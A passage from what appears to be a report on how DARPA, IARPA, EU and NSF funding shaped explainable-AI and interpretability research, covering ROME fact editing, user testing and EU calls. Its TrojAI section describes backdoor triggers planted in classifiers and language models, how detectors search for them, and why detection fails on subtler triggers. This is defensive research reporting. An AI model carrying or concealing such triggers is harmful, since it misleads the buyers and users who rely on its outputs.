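K and V are the keys and values that the layer already stores. The new weights must produce the new answer for the Space Needle and keep all other answers as close as possible to the old ones.

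To test whether an edited model had learned a fact or only how to repeat a sentence, Meng and colleagues built a set of 21,919 false facts, with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. After ROME's edits, the language model GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer in 100 per cent of cases and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. It still preferred the right answer for 75.4 per cent of similar subjects, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. After fine-tuning, the usual way to retrain a model, it did so for 40.4 per cent.

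A successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that the fact was stored there before the edit. Meng and colleagues suspected that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmarks.

Other researchers have kept using the method. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, a successor that can make far more edits at once, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to a language model with a different design. But *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that both methods increasingly damage other facts in the model as edits accumulate.

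### Who paid for the work

The papers' acknowledgements show who paid at each step:

| Work | Test of cause | DARPA's XAI programme | Other funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, April 2017 | None | No | National Science Foundation (NSF), Office of Naval Research, MIT, Toyota, Google, Amazon, Facebook |
| Expanded Network Dissection, November 2017 | None | Yes | The same |
| *GAN Dissection*, 2018 | Switching units off and on | Yes | NSF, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab |
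| *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, 2020 | Changing a rule in the weights | Yes | NSF, another DARPA programme |
| ROME, 2022 | Restoring activity, then changing a fact in the weights | Yes | Open Philanthropy, another DARPA programme, two Israeli funders |

The same XAI contract number appears in papers from 2017 to 2022, apart from an apparent misprint in *GAN Dissection*. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), also by Bau and colleagues, lists the same contract along with Spanish and Hong Kong funders.

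One NSF grant supported all the image papers, from the first Network Dissection paper to 2020. Its title, "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations", suggests that NSF funded this kind of research before DARPA did. The acknowledgements don't list amounts, so they can't show which funder contributed most.

### How far testing on people spread

DARPA's emphasis on users had little visible effect on these papers. Crowd workers judged the realism of *GAN Dissection*'s pictures. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from language models edited with ROME and with fine-tuning. They found that ROME's texts fitted the new facts better but were somewhat less fluent. Both trials tested the models' output, not whether anyone understood the models better.

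In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to measure how common user tests are across the field. The US defence department funded the study. The team worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research literature, for English-language papers on explainable, interpretable, understandable or transparent AI. Excluding reviews and workshop papers, they found 18,254.

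A narrower search left 253 papers that also contained phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each paper, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 (54 per cent) had tested their method on people. Those 128 made up 0.7 per cent of all 18,254 papers. Suh had expected 30 or 40 per cent, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

The 0.7 per cent figure is almost certainly too low. The narrower search looked for "human" or "user" just before one of a few words, such as "test", "trial" or "interview". The list left out "study", so the search would miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues did not score the other 18,001 papers. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent, but smaller surveys they cite found higher rates. In one, about a fifth of 300 papers from leading AI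 conferences had evaluated explanations with users. In another, 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning had done so.

Even if the share were one in five, most papers would lack such a test. Some don't need one, such as those that use explanations to make a scientific discovery that experts can check directly. But some of the 128 tests were poor. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many evaluations only asked people whether they found the method explainable.

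The study does not compare DARPA's teams with others, or papers from before the programme with later ones, so it cannot measure DARPA's influence. But DARPA's teams tested explanations on thousands of people while their contracts called for it, and such testing did not become standard elsewhere.

The psychology team's scales seem to have had a similar fate. The team kept working on them, and Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists its members' publications on evaluating AI up to 2023. But the crude yes-or-no questions that Suh and colleagues found suggest that many other researchers did not use the scales.

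### Military and medical use

Kitware's toolkit, XAITK, has the clearest record of military adoption. Kitware built the first version in a year, and the toolkit then moved to JATIC, an AI-testing programme run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). The Pentagon renamed that office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

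CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists XAITK's saliency maps among its testing tools. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests how well image models perform under changed conditions. Kitware (2023) described an earlier $1.7 million contract as funding for software that simulates different camera settings, so the money only partly reflects demand for explanations.

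Kitware's *Release Notes* list 19 versions of the saliency software, which shows that engineers maintain it but not how many people use it. In November 2024 Kitware still described wider adoption across the defence department as a goal. The intended user has also changed, from the analyst DARPA had in mind to an engineer who tests a model before anyone relies on it.

Carnegie Mellon's team also worked with TrojAI, an IARPA programme, to adapt its work into a tool that helps a person find hidden triggers in image classifiers. According to Turek, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems.

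Rutgers and GE Healthcare got as far as testing their system in a small trial with chest X-rays. Neither Turek's presentation nor the published study reports that any hospital adopted the system.

### Did the programme create a field?

One view is that DARPA created a field and trained its people. Bau's career is good evidence for this. The XAI contract supported Bau's research at MIT for years, and Bau now leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared facility for studying large AI models. ROME's method of editing weights comes directly from the 2020 paper on image generators, whose acknowledgements list only DARPA, NSF and a gift of hardware from Nvidia. Researchers still draw on the work. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains *GAN Dissection* step by step, and *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) cites both ROME and Bau's research on individual units.

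The rival view is that today's mechanistic interpretability grew mainly in company laboratories, with private money. Chris Olah and colleagues published influential studies of the parts of image networks at Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in 2020, and a group at Anthropic extended the approach to language models in 2021. Anthropic also helped popularise sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's mixed activity into meaningful features. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats both these features and single neurons as units to explain.

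Company research also influenced Bau's line of work. *GAN Dissection* cites Olah's 2018 study, and Meng and colleagues' ROME paper relied partly on Anthropic's finding that attention copies information. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, supported three of ROME's four authors with a grant for AI alignment. As late as 2024, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* was still arguing for the use of mechanistic methods within explainable AI, drawing on Olah's comparison of a network's weights to a computer program. The need for that argument suggests that mechanistic interpretability did not grow out of DARPA's programme.

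The second view is more convincing for mechanistic interpretability as a whole, because the companies contributed more to its central methods of studying circuits and features. DARPA has a strong claim to have supported one important branch, the work on locating and editing what a network has learned. Saying that DARPA created this branch would be too strong, since Network Dissection came first and NSF was already funding the work.

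DARPA's money also seems to have mattered more to this branch than its written criteria did. The call was for explanations that would help an analyst or operator, but ROME does not give either a reason for any particular output. Bau's group could pursue a scientific question for years in a programme focused on users, probably because Raytheon BBN's wider project supplied the interface and explanations that DARPA required.

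## TrojAI: scoring methods on hidden test models

While DARPA was testing explanations on people, IARPA ran TrojAI, which paid teams to write software that inspects a trained model and estimates whether someone has hidden a trigger in it. The evaluators already knew the right answers. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier altered to mistake stop signs with yellow squares on them for speed limit signs. The classifier reads ordinary signs correctly, so a normal accuracy test does not reveal the problem.

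*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, covers TrojAI from its call for proposals in May 2019 to its last rounds in late 2024. IARPA had in mind a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot check how the supplier trained it. It funded four teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International, with university groups such as Purdue's working under them. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI, and to removing triggers as well as detecting them.

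### How NIST ran the test

For each round, NIST and its partners prepared a collection of models, about half of them altered. They published some, labelled as altered or unaltered, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept others secret for scoring, and in most rounds held back a further set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the secret test through repeated attempts. Over the whole programme they made 19,264 models, from malware classifiers with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

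Teams never saw the test models. They sent their detectors to NIST as packaged software, and NIST ran the software on machines cut off from the internet and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. A team could submit about twice a day. IARPA wanted detectors that work automatically, and hiding the models kept teams from examining them by hand. Outsiders could also enter, but they engaged less than IARPA had hoped.

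### Two ways to score a detector

A detector gives each model a probability, from 0 to 1, that it contains a trigger. At first NIST ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln(qᵢ)

N is the number of models, and qᵢ is the probability that the detector assigned to the right answer for model i. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.7 probability of being altered, q is 0.3. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. IARPA set the target for the early rounds at half that, 0.345, which a detector would reach by giving the right answer a probability of about 0.71 for every model.

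The other score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve shows how many altered models a detector catches, and how many clean ones it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for flagging a model changes. The area under it equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

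Suppose two detectors examine the same four models:

| Model | Truth | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Altered | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| B | Altered | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| C | Clean | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| D | Clean | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The first detector gave the right answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, so its loss is (0.22 + 0.51 + 1.20 + 0.11) ÷ 4 = 0.51. The detector correctly ranked three of the four possible pairs of an altered model and a clean one, all except B and C, so its AUC is 0.75.

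The second detector ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. But it gives the clean models far too high a probability of containing a trojan, and its loss is 0.99, worse than answering 0.5 every time. A user could fix this by flagging only models that score above 0.92.

Many early TrojAI detectors could tell altered models from clean ones fairly well but gave badly calibrated probabilities. Teams spent significant time adjusting the probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers so that a single mistake would lower their score less. IARPA eventually made AUC the main score for this reason. The teams' response is unusually direct evidence that a performance measure changed what researchers did, although the change did little to help them find triggers.

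### Which methods won

The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text, object detection, malware, simple game-playing agents and large language models. This selection shows how the test and the leading scores changed:

| Round | What the models did | Published models | Hidden test models | Leading AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| April 2021 | Judged the sentiment of text | 48 | 480 | 0.94 |
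| February 2023 | Detected objects in images | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Moved through a simple game world | 238 | 238 | 1.00 |
| April 2024 | Generated text | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| August 2024 | Classified Windows malware | 120 | 462 | About 0.72 |
| October 2024 | Followed written instructions | 11 | 136 | Below 0.6 |

Purdue's group met the loss target in all four image rounds held in 2020 and early 2021, with losses between 0.30 and 0.34. NIST later published fewer models with answers to encourage methods that work without hundreds of examples.

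Most detectors used one of two approaches. In weight analysis, the detector computes statistics from the suspect model's weights, such as their average and spread, without running the model. A second program, trained on the published models, learns which statistics go with triggers. This method is fast. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes to check all the models in one malware round and scored 0.99. But it scored only 0.75 on object detection in 2023, and in tests with a fixed dataset its accuracy fell as the models grew.

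The other approach, trigger inversion, searches for the trigger. The program repeatedly adjusts a patch or phrase to find one that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many inputs. If a small patch does this too reliably, the model is probably altered. The search can be slow. For object detection in 2022, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, while existing programs took about 50 hours on average. Purdue's group built a program that narrowed the search and finished in a few hundred seconds. The time limit seems to have shaped this design, though the idea of searching for triggers is older than TrojAI.

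Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. That category is rather loose. It includes Purdue's winning method for language models, which searches for the response a trigger produces rather than the trigger itself, and SRI's method for game-playing agents, which measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its choices. In one example, an altered agent showed no sign of treating lava as something to avoid.

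According to the final report, a detector that works on one kind of AI often fails on another, and removing a trigger without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. IARPA scored each removal method by multiplying the share of the trigger's effect it eliminated by the share of the model's general ability it preserved. The best language-model entry shown in the report scored 0.52 out of 1. The report calls large language models a "security crisis" and advises organisations not to rely on any single safeguard.

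### A person with a tool

Carnegie Mellon's tool for finding triggers, which came out of TrojAI's joint work with DARPA's XAI programme, leaves the final judgement to the user. It alters pictures until the suspect classifier gets them wrong, then shows the user the results. If the classifier has been tampered with, the changes may contain shapes or colours that hint at the trigger. The user can crop one out, paste it onto other pictures and see whether the classifier gets those wrong too.

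Turek gave no scores to support the claim that a person with this tool beat the automated systems of September 2020. TrojAI had then been holding rounds for only a few months, so the comparison was with its earliest detectors. Turek recommended that automated systems screen models first and that people make the final decision.

*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes a method that closely matches Turek's account and reports a small trial of it. Fifteen people with a computer science background, in three groups of five, examined classifiers from TrojAI's practice round and judged which had been altered. The paper concludes that the method was easier to interpret and helped people find the altered classifiers. With five people per group, the trial only weakly supports that conclusion.

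As DARPA wanted, this trial tested whether people could use what the tool showed them, and TrojAI's models provided a right answer to check their answers against. But tools of this kind could not compete on TrojAI's leaderboard, because NIST accepted only detectors that ran without human help.

### What the score rewarded

TrojAI scored detectors on whether they gave the right answer, which they could do without anyone understanding the model. When the evaluators made many test models by retraining copies of one public model, a detector could subtract the public model's weights and look for anything odd in the difference. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made detection significantly easier. The evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, but that was too expensive for language models.

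One of the simplest weight-analysis methods treats a model's weights as a long list of numbers and draws a straight dividing line between altered and clean models. It scored between 0.96 and 1.00 in several TrojAI rounds whose models were typically made by retraining. On two groups of models from a separate 2022 contest, all trained from scratch, it scored 0.54 and 0.44, about the same as guessing. The scores rose to 0.87 and 0.90 when the researchers sorted the weights by size, so that their position no longer mattered. The triggers had therefore left a real trace in the weights, but the method needed the weights sorted to detect it when the models had no common starting point.

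In the April 2024 language-model round, each trigger produced a fixed response, which the altered models had learned almost word for word. Once a model had produced the first word, it was nearly certain to produce the rest. Purdue's program tried every possible first word, checked for this unusual certainty, and scored a perfect 1.00. The evaluators then made models whose triggers changed the meaning of an answer instead, for example by adding an advertisement for an invented product. In the October 2024 round, no detector reached 0.6.

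Even a small change in the models could lower a detector's score. Four teams had perfect scores in the April 2024 round, and the evaluators later ran those teams' best detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance. In a similar check on question-answering models from a 2023 round, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. NIST warned on the leaderboard pages that the scores applied only to the dataset in question and did not show a detector's general quality.

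TrojAI addressed human understanding mainly in side studies. For a contest in 2024, members of the evaluation team built a program that turns a recovered trigger into a picture people might recognise. A hundred people tried to pick each trigger from a list of eight. They identified a clownfish 92 per cent of the time and a fork 85 per cent, but an apple only 3 per cent, worse than guessing. The program had the second-best average in the contest.

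The evaluators also trained linear probes to detect when a trigger was active in a language model. The typical probe scored 0.993, and most of the signal was present by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. This finding concerns where the behaviour arises, which TrojAI's leaderboard did not score. The probes would not have helped competitors either, because training one requires knowing the trigger.

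The best argument for TrojAI's approach is that scoring methods against known answers quickly exposes those that do not work, even if they produce persuasive pictures or satisfy users. SRI's detector scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on malware classifiers, but 0.51 on object detection in February 2023.

Because the evaluators knew the answers, they could also measure some of the leaderboard's weaknesses. They ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on the other rounds' models and found that some worked only on the round they were built for. Detectors from Purdue's group worked more broadly as the rounds went on. In the last of these rounds, several teams' detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but did about equally well on both hidden sets. The teams had fitted their detectors to the published models, but apparently had not learned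 the hidden test through repeated attempts.

In the March 2021 round, some of the models labelled clean turned out to contain triggers. A more basic problem is that ordinary training can produce weaknesses that behave much like planted triggers, for instance when a model learns to associate cows with grass. The final report calls these "natural trojans". If a detector had found one in a clean model, NIST would have counted it as a false alarm even though the fault was real.

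## European Union funding for explainable and trustworthy AI

The European Union funded research on explainable AI through two successive research programmes, Horizon 2020 (2014 to 2020) and Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027). In both, the European Commission publishes topics, and groups of organisations compete for funding to work on them, while the European Research Council (ERC) funds individual scientists who choose their own topics. The EU did not use anything like TrojAI's hidden test models or leaderboard for this research.

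### How the Commission chooses projects

A consortium needs at least three independent participants from three different member states or associated countries, according to Business Finland's *Cluster 4*, a guide for applicants. Small projects typically receive €3 million to €5 million and large ones €5 million to €10 million. Each topic has a list of expected outcomes and often a technology readiness level. For trustworthy AI the Commission usually set a target of 4 to 5, meaning the technology should work in a laboratory or a realistic setting by the end of the project but does not have to be ready for sale.

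Outside experts score each proposal for excellence, impact, and the quality and efficiency of its implementation, according to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe selection process*. The wording of a topic affects the score on two of the Commission's forms. On the *Evaluation form (HE FPA)* (2021), used for long-term partnerships, experts mark each criterion from 0 to 5, and a proposal needs at least 3. They give credit, even for excellence, only as far as the work matches the description in the work programme, the document that contains the topics. The *Evaluation form (HE Cofund)* (2021), for programmes that the EU finances jointly with others, uses the same scale and ties impact to credible pathways towards the outcomes the Commission has specified. If experts judge ordinary research projects in the same way, a topic's expected outcomes are part of the scoring rules as well as goals.

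### A call that researchers helped to shape

CHIST-ERA, a network of national research funders, runs joint calls with support from Horizon 2020. Its *Call 2019 for Research Proposals* (2019) had a budget of about €16 million for two topics, explainable machine learning and computing for environmental sustainability. Teams needed partners in at least three countries, and each partner received money from its own national or regional funder.

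CHIST-ERA expected researchers to design explanation into AI systems from data collection onward. It recognised that different people need different explanations, and asked for measurements of how well explanations work "at the human and the technical levels", such as improvements in transparency, trust and usability. It did not mention faithfulness, although the "objective benchmarks" it also wanted could have tested it.

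CHIST-ERA invited researchers to a workshop in Tallinn in June 2019 to identify challenges and promising directions, and it based the scope of this call on the results. If a project fits such a call closely, this may be because people with the same interests helped to define the topic.

Teams submitted 162 short proposals and 79 full ones, according to ERA-LEARN's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019*. NCN (2020), Poland's National Science Centre, reported that 17 projects won funding across the two topics. ANR's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019* (2021) lists those with French partners, including XPM, on predicting when machines need maintenance; INFORM, on neural networks that analyse medical scans; and XAIface, on "measuring and improving" the explainability of face recognition. All three fit CHIST-ERA's request for use cases in specific areas, and XAIface also fits its request for measurement.

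### How "trustworthy AI" entered the calls

In 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The seven requirements in the guidelines cover transparency, human control, safety, privacy, fairness, accountability, and effects on society and the environment.

Explainability is part of transparency, which is one of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Commission could therefore fund a great deal of research on trustworthy AI that had little to do with explainability.

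The 2021 call HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-01 required applicants to choose one of five research areas: transparency, new learning methods, greener AI, AI on small devices near sensors, and systems that cope with complex social effects. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, publishes the call's text under the title *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*.

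The Commission wanted approaches to transparency that increase users' understanding, "therefore increasing trust in such systems". This wording implies that trust rises with understanding, whereas DARPA had asked only for appropriate trust.

Besides producing scientific results, projects had to demonstrate their progress through use cases. Where appropriate, they were to develop tools for testing, auditing and certifying AI, and the Commission encouraged them to propose standards "in support of the Commission regulatory framework". That framework was presumably the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, six months before the deadline. Every project had to set aside time to work with other EU projects and share its results on AI-on-demand, a public platform.

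The Commission asked applicants to measure progress with "qualitative and quantitative KPIs" (key performance indicators), demonstrators and benchmarks, but let them choose which ones. A consortium could rigorously test whether its explanations accurately described how the model worked, or only count the users who liked them.

In later calls the Commission repeated, with small changes, a sentence asking projects to help make AI trustworthy. The 2021 version based trustworthiness on ethical principles and on fundamental rights such as privacy. The version in the 2023 call on efficient trustworthy AI based it on accuracy, robustness, safety, ethical principles and reliability, according to CORDIS. That call had a budget of €35 million, according to EKT's *A human-centred and ethical development of digital and industrial technologies*. The 2024 version restored fundamental rights, alongside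 robustness, safety and reliability. None of the three versions includes transparency. The criterion of "trustworthy AI" seems to have been loose enough to suit almost any applied AI project, and it probably influenced the tools and use cases around the research more than the choice of scientific method.

The 2024 call, HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-02, had explainability in its title. The Commission acknowledged in CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI* that explaining the outputs of generative AI is "normally not possible with current explainable AI methods". It gave the rapid commercial growth of generative AI, which the 2021 call had not mentioned, as a reason for the new call.

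The Commission suggested remedies including new architectures, systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge, and models that keep learning after training. It did not suggest studying the internal computations of existing large models, but applicants could propose other methods. Projects could sacrifice some accuracy and efficiency for explainability and robustness, as long as the loss was "acceptable". They needed to contribute to only one of two outcomes, better robustness or better explainability, so even here a project could win funding without working mainly on explanations.

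The Commission came closer to a common test in 2024, when it expected the winning teams to take part in a separate innovation challenge on explainability and robustness.

Ideal-ist, which republishes EU calls, lists a 2026 pilot for RAISE, the "Resource for AI science in Europe". The pilot is meant to fund AI science and may build on earlier networks of research centres. Its title does not mention explainability or trustworthiness.

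### When only perfect marks win

Competition for this money varied greatly. The figures for 2021 proposals come from Ideal-ist's page on that call, and the number of winners comes from *Meet the TrustWorthy AI Cluster*, published by EVENFLOW, one of the nine projects. The 2024 figures come from Ideal-ist's *Explainable and Robust AI*.

| Call | Budget | Proposals | Funded | Place of explainability |
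|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIST-ERA, 2019 | About €16 million | 162 | 17 | One of two topics |
| Horizon Europe, 2021 | €36 million | 38 | 9 | Part of one research area out of five |
| Horizon Europe, 2024 | €15 million | 131 | 3 | Part of one outcome out of two |

In 2024 the experts found 92 proposals good enough to fund. Fourteen of them scored at least 14 out of 15, but only those with full marks won funding, so doubts about a single expected outcome could be enough to rule a proposal out.

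This gives applicants a strong reason to address every item in the topic, even those that matter little to their research. The Commission therefore has great influence over what consortia promise, but less control over what they do three years later.

### LORE, from a grant without a set topic

Fosca Giannotti, a computer scientist in Pisa, won an ERC Advanced Grant under the 2018 call. The ERC sets no topics for these grants and chooses proposals only for their scientific excellence. As described in CORDIS's *Justifying AI decision making*, Giannotti's proposal opens with the story of a wealthy friend whose bank offered very little credit on a new card. The bank's algorithm had lowered the friend's score because the previous owner of the friend's house had bad credit. Giannotti promised methods that would explain single decisions and then combine many of these explanations into a simple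 account of the whole system.

The first of these already existed. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE. Like LIME, LORE treats the model as a black box and imitates its behaviour around one case. But it produces rules instead of weights, and also gives counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the model to decide differently.

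Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. LORE proceeds as follows:

1. Make artificial applicants who resemble the clerk. For half of them, look for people the model would also refuse, and for the other half, people it would accept.
2. Train a small decision tree on these artificial applicants and the model's decisions about them.
3. Follow the clerk's path through the tree. In Guidotti and colleagues' example, the path gives the rule "if the applicant is 25 or younger, is a clerk and has an income of 900 or less, refuse".
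4. Find every path in the tree that ends in a loan, and keep those that require the fewest changes.

The example tree has four paths to a loan. The clerk could follow one by earning more than 900 and another by having a different kind of job. The other two require two changes each, such as being over 25 and earning more than 1,500, so LORE leaves them out.

The first step uses a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution. It starts with copies of the clerk and runs for ten generations. In each, it keeps the fittest candidates, swaps some of their features and changes others at random. For candidates who should get the same decision as the clerk, fitness is:

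fitness(z) = I(b(z) = b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

Here x is the clerk, z is the artificial applicant and b is the bank's model. The distance d(x, z) runs from 0 for identical applicants to 1 for very different ones. I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An artificial applicant at a distance of 0.1 scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if the model refuses the loan and 0.9 if it grants it. An exact copy of the clerk scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the search moves away from copies. To find applicants with the opposite decision, LORE repeats the search but rewards a different decision instead of the same one.

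LIME generates its variations at random. If the model would refuse nearly all of them, they reveal little about the boundary where refusals end. LORE's search produces many cases close to that boundary.

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on models trained on three datasets, covering income, repeat offending and credit. The tree matched the model's decision for 96 per cent of the people whose cases it had to explain. LORE matched the model's decision more often than LIME did in six of nine combinations of model and dataset.

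The counterfactuals were much less reliable. When the researchers applied the changes that LORE proposed, the model behaved as the tree predicted only 59 per cent of the time, so a clerk who changed jobs on LORE's advice could easily be refused again. Four simpler ways of generating similar cases did worse, scoring between 35 and 50 per cent.

Some counterfactuals are also impossible to act on. In one example from the data on repeat offending, LORE explains a "high risk" label partly by the person's race, and one counterfactual changes that race. This is useless as advice, though it could alert an inspector to possible discrimination. The inspector would still have to check the model itself, because the rule comes from LORE's decision tree.

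Guidotti and colleagues wrote that LORE's rules were easier to understand than LIME's weights, but they left testing this with people for later.

### What the ERC grant added

Guidotti and colleagues posted the LORE paper in May 2018, before the ERC had chosen the winners of that year's call. CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, which contains the project's report for the period to September 2025, presents LORE as the core of the project. It also says the project's classification of explanation methods builds on a survey with more than 7,000 citations, which the group had posted in February 2018. The ERC seems to have chosen a group that already had a promising method and funded its further work.

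The group went on to extend LORE to images, time series and medical records. It built GLocalX, which merges many local rules into a description of the whole model, as Giannotti had promised. It also published a software library for comparing explanation methods, and studied trust with more than 200 health professionals. The project produced about 150 publications, and 14 doctoral students wrote theses on explainable AI. Giannotti had named health and fraud detection as priorities for case studies, but the report describes only medical ones.

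Giannotti had also offered a benchmarking platform and an ethical and legal framework, although no topic required either. Both closely resemble the toolkits and guidelines that the Commission later requested from consortia. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, is a likely reason Giannotti offered them. Guidotti and colleagues cited its requirement for "meaningful" information about automated decisions as a motive for LORE. European projects would therefore probably have had some of their practical emphasis without the Commission's topics.

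### What two consortia promised and reported

NL4XAI, a Horizon 2020 training network that began in October 2019, set out to train 11 early-career researchers to build AI systems that explain themselves in ordinary language, according to CORDIS's *Making it easier for machines to explain their decisions*. The network planned to produce explanations that non-experts would find intuitive, run tests on people in specific use cases, and combine its main results in a common open-source framework.

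CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* covers the network's first two years. By September 2021 the network had published some conference papers and organised two workshops on natural language and explainable AI. It still described the framework and the tests on people as plans, which is reasonable for doctoral projects at that stage. It later held a final conference, and the public deliverables listed in CORDIS's *Interactive Natural Language Technology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* include a website and several press releases. Such deliverables show that a consortium met its obligations, but they are little evidence of whether anybody understood an AI system better.

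The expert group's idea of trustworthy AI influenced NL4XAI, which wrote that it had to validate explainable systems against the group's assessment list. The list covers all seven requirements, so a researcher who generates sentences about a model's decision has to consider privacy and environmental effects as well as whether the sentences are true. The list encourages broad checks, but it is a poor substitute for measuring faithfulness.

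ENEXA won €3,991,270 under the 2021 call and ran from October 2022 to September 2025. ENEXA's *Efficient Explainable Learning on Knowledge Graphs* concerns explainable learning on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as "Paris" and "France" joined by "capital of". The project's stated objective begins by calling explainable AI "key to achieving a human-centred and ethical development of digital and industrial solutions". The part of Horizon Europe that funded ENEXA uses almost the same phrase in its heading, with "technologies" in place of "solutions".

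Borrowed phrases are weak evidence that a call changed the research. EVENFLOW's description of the nine winning projects also repeats the call almost word for word, but it describes proposals for standards as part of the projects' work, when the Commission had only encouraged them. ENEXA's list of partners is better evidence. It includes the EU's Satellite Centre, the German accounting-software company DATEV and the web-analysis company webLyzard, alongside two universities and a research centre. The Commission had required use cases and strongly encouraged applicants to include European companies. A university group interested only in algorithms would otherwise have had little reason to assemble this team.

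Later projects follow a similar pattern. HaDEA (2026), the EU agency for health and digital projects, describes one that is building AI to simulate physical phenomena such as turbulence and weather. The team plans to test it in nuclear energy, high-energy physics and meteorology. The project treats uncertainty estimates as a precondition for interpretable results. Such estimates are useful to a meteorologist, but producing them is a different goal from finding out how the network computes its forecast.

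### Is the consortium model worth its cost?

The most visible drawback is the administrative work. A full proposal for the 2024 call could run to 45 pages, and 128 of the 131 proposals failed. The 92 that passed the quality threshold requested about €673 million, nearly 45 times the budget. Independent observers rated the evaluation "very good" and found it fair, so the wasted effort came more from the number of applicants and the small budget than from careless judging. The observers did recommend more consistent scoring, which matters when half a mark decides the result.

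Two projects funded under the wider 2024 call list 15 and 16 participants. Once funded, the participants have to agree on a plan, report on it and coordinate across borders. The Commission also expects them to collaborate with other projects.

One weakness of the emphasis on tools is that a three-year grant such as ENEXA's can pay people to write software, but somebody else usually has to maintain it afterwards. The AI-on-demand platform gives projects a place to share their results, but sharing them does not keep the code working. DARPA's XAITK toolkit survived partly because the Pentagon gave Kitware further contracts.

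The choice of subjects is the most serious criticism for anyone who hoped to learn how large models work inside. LORE was designed to work without access to a model's internals. The 2021 call did not mention large generative models. In 2024 the Commission acknowledged that existing methods could not explain them, but it had only €15 million for a topic that also covered robustness. Technology readiness levels may also put off researchers in mechanistic interpretability, because finding the layer where a language model recalls a fact can be important but does not fit naturally on that scale.

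The case for the programme rests more on people than on particular tools. NL4XAI and the ERC project together trained, or planned to train, about 25 researchers, who can move to new methods when old ones become outdated. Consortia also bring public bodies into the research. The EU's Satellite Centre was a full partner in ENEXA, so engineers could learn what its analysts needed while still designing the system.

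## The US National Science Foundation: project grants and a shared facility

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a federal agency that funds research in most fields of science and engineering, mainly at universities. Like the European Research Council, it lets many researchers choose their own questions, but it also runs programmes on set themes. In 2024 it began funding a shared facility, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), where scientists can run experiments on the internal computations of very large language models.

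### Merit review

In 2021 NSF said it received about 55,000 proposals a year and funded about 11,000 of them. A program officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff, reads each proposal and usually asks three to ten outside experts to review it. The officer considers their advice and recommends a decision to the division head.

Reviewers judge proposals on "intellectual merit", the potential to advance knowledge, and "broader impacts", the potential to benefit society. A proposal has to do well on both. For each criterion, reviewers consider how original the idea is, how sound the plan is, how well qualified the team is and whether it has the resources it needs. They also ask whether the plan includes "a mechanism to assess success", which the applicants choose themselves.

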